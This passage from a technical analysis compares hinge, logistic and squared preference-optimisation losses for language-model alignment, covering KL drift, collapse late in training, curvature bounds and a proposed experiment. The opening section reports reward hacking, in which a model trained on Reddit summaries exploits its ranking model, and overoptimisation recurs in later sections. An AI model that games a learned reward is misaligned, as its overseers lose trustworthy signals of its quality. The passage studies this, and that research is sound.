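The raw hinge had the lowest PaLM 2-L score in all nine combinations of task and pair source. On Reddit it also had the highest scores from the ranking model and the gold model, a pattern Liu and colleagues call reward hacking. The gold model learned from the same human preferences as the ranking model, so the two may share some errors. On dialogue the raw hinge had the lowest scores from all three models, which looks like a failure to learn the task rather than exploitation of the ranking model.

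Overoptimisation caused by greater drift could plausibly explain the Reddit result. Length might also contribute, because the example verdicts in PaLM 2-L's Reddit prompt list conciseness as a strength several times, and training with SLiC-HF's raw hinge loss produced long summaries. Without KL measurements, we can't tell from the scores whether drift, length or both were responsible.

The result also applies to a threshold of 20 nats, whereas SLiC-HF used 1. A smaller threshold might have removed much of the disadvantage. Liu and colleagues varied the scale on Reddit but did not publish a separate sweep for each loss.

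### Late in training

The largest difference between losses comes from a study that did not test the hinge loss. Agarwal and colleagues trained T5-large on Reddit summaries with the logistic and squared losses, each in a raw and a normalised version, without a supervised term. At regular intervals, they used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare the trained models' summaries with the SFT model's.

Both logistic runs peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. The squared-loss runs improved at a similar rate but stayed near their peak. The log-probabilities of preferred and dispreferred outputs fell sharply under the logistic loss but only mildly under the squared loss.

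Normalisation had a small effect. With the squared loss, the normalised version was slightly but consistently better. With the logistic loss, the judge at first slightly preferred the raw version's summaries and later strongly preferred the normalised version's, but by then both models had become poor.

The difference in β (0.1 for the logistic loss, 0.5 for the squared loss) explains part of the contrast, as it does for the final margins in these runs. With 90% agreement among raters, the best margin would be 22 nats for the logistic loss and 1.6 for the squared loss. Agarwal and colleagues also tried β values of 0.5 and 1.0 for the logistic loss and chose 0.1 because it gave the best results. If they judged this by peak performance, a larger β might have been more stable but done less well early on.

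Still, β probably isn't the whole explanation. Squared-loss runs at β = 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 did not differ significantly, so the squared loss was apparently stable at the β where the logistic loss collapsed.

The logistic runs' final margin of about 73 nats would be optimal only if raters preferred y+ about 99.93% of the time. Real agreement is much lower; the ranking model in the RSO paper matched human choices on only 73% of held-out Reddit pairs. In these runs, noise in human preferences did not limit the margin the way theory suggests it could under the logistic loss, perhaps because the model had fitted individual labels. A hinge at β = 0.1 would have stopped widening each pair's margin at 10 nats, but it is unknown whether that would have prevented the collapse.

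The Pythia models could decline much sooner. The quarter of an epoch after which loosely constrained runs often peaked is only about 180 updates at a batch size of 128, and the learning rate was still rising for the first 150. (The paper's main text links the early peak to loose KL constraints, while a caption in its appendix refers to a "low KL budget", which would normally mean a tight one. The first version fits the plots' general pattern of rising KL and falling quality.)

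Training statistics do little to predict this decline. For DPO and the hinge loss, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found almost no correlation between the win rate and how accurately a model ranked the pairs. For IPO there was a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The preference loss predicted the win rate no better, so a developer can't tell from a falling hinge loss when to stop training.

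### What the curvature bound implies for a hinge

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the squared loss's stability to its curvature. A central step in their proof shows that if the average loss is within ε of its minimum and the curvature is at least c, the mean squared error of the margins is at most 2ε/c.

With ε = 0.01, the squared loss has curvature c = 2, so the typical error in u is at most 0.1. The logistic loss had a curvature of about 0.00066 at the end of their run, so the typical error could be as large as 5.5.

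It would be easy to conclude that a hinge must do worse still, because its curvature is zero except at the kink. But the theorem doesn't really apply to the hinge, for reasons that depend on the labels:

- If raters sometimes disagree about each pair, the average hinge loss rises on both sides of u = 1, and over a limited range this can do the work of curvature. But the theorem also assumes that one model can minimise the expected loss on every pair at once. The three-output bandit already breaks this assumption, because the leads between a, b and c cannot all be exactly 1.
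- If raters always agree, a lead of 2 is acceptable and such a model exists. But now the loss is completely flat beyond u = 1, so a low loss puts no limit on the margins.

An appendix to the paper relaxes the assumption about a single best model, but an error of 1 is large when the target is 1. The paper's discussion of hinges covers only the squared hinge, which is curved only below u = 1. The bound is thus a reason to prefer the squared loss to the logistic loss, but it is not evidence for or against drift under SLiC's hinge.

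### Whether the shape only rescales β

Each experiment fits one of two interpretations. In the first, the shape of the loss changes how far a model moves at a given β, and careful tuning removes the difference. In the second, some losses give better quality than others at the same KL, so a developer who chooses the wrong loss cannot recover the lost quality by tuning.

The first reading has good support for the normalised hinge loss and the logistic loss. The two gave nearly the same curves in Tang and colleagues' experiments, behaved alike in the Pythia models and had similar scores in the RSO paper. These studies used different models and judges, so their agreement is stronger evidence than any single result.

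The squared loss is harder to judge. Its stability late in training gives a developer more time to stop, which is valuable even if its best trade-off between KL and quality is no better. But the evidence for an advantage comes from comparisons at equal β or equal training time. At equal KL, Tang and colleagues found no clear advantage, though the limits on precision described above apply.

The second reading is more plausible for the raw hinge. Changing β alters how strong a normalised loss's updates are and where they stop, but it cannot turn a normalised hinge into a raw one. The raw hinge's updates come mainly from pairs that the SFT model ranks wrongly, and some of those pairs have wrong labels. If some of these updates were wasted, we would expect the consistently low PaLM 2-L scores that the raw hinge gets, though nobody tuned its threshold separately.

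There is also a theoretical limit on what a better loss could achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, analyse a simplified problem in which the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. No policy with a reverse KL of K nats can then improve the average reward by more than

σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

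where M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With K = 2, the largest possible gain is 2σ, whatever loss produced the policy.

The second part of the limit depends only on the data. For 92,000 comparisons, it is about 12 nats if every response is relevant to every prompt, and lower otherwise. In this model, KL beyond that point cannot raise the ceiling. The DPO models in Song and colleagues' experiments ended at 45 and 69 nats, so they had probably moved much further than their data could justify, although real rewards are neither independent nor exactly normal.

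Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in reward. They optimised against separate reward models and did not test hinge, logistic or squared losses on a policy. Their theory allows losses to differ below the ceiling, because more of the KL from one loss could come from changes unrelated to quality.

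### An experiment that would decide between them

The missing experiment would compare the raw and normalised hinges, the logistic loss and the squared loss at equal KL instead of equal β, with and without the supervised term. Adding a squared hinge would help test whether the squared loss's pull on pairs past their target has any effect.

All the models should start from the same SFT model and train on the same pairs. The amount of data must also stay fixed, because more comparisons can make a larger KL worthwhile, as Aouad and colleagues' analysis shows. Synthetic labels from a large gold model would give a known standard of quality, and a second judge that shares no training data with the gold model could reveal disagreement like that in the RSO results.

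A grid of five losses, seven values of β, two settings of the supervised term and three random seeds would take 210 runs. The main Pythia comparison had 63, so this grid would be practical only with fairly small models. Checkpoints should start well before a quarter of an epoch. At each one, the experimenter would sample outputs for held-out prompts and estimate the reverse KL, then compare win rates at fixed KL levels such as 2, 5, 10 and 20 nats.

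The test also needs many more prompts than earlier ones used. An 80% chance of detecting a 2-percentage-point difference between two win rates near 50% requires about 9,800 independent judgements per model. Using the same prompts for every model would probably reduce this number, but 256 would still be far too few.

Weights from 0 to 500 on the supervised term barely changed the scores in the RSO paper, so the experimenter should confirm before the main runs that the chosen weight changes KL or the log-probability of the targets. Fresh samples from the SFT model would be the cleanest targets, since the term is then equivalent to a forward KL penalty. A second version with human-written targets would show the effect of SLiC-HF's usual choice.

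If the loss's shape only rescales β, the normalised losses will have the same win rate at equal KL, whatever β and training time produced that KL. If the squared loss still had a higher win rate at equal KL, that would show that shape matters in itself. The supervised term could likewise either slow a model's movement along the same curve of win rate against KL or raise the curve by keeping probability on good text.

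An extension could replace the fixed pairs with new ones sampled from the current model, as Guo and colleagues did for DPO, IPO and SLiC in their 2024 work on online AI feedback. The squared loss then contains a true KL penalty, while the hinge loss does not. If the two losses drifted differently only with the new pairs, that would suggest the source of the samples is the cause.
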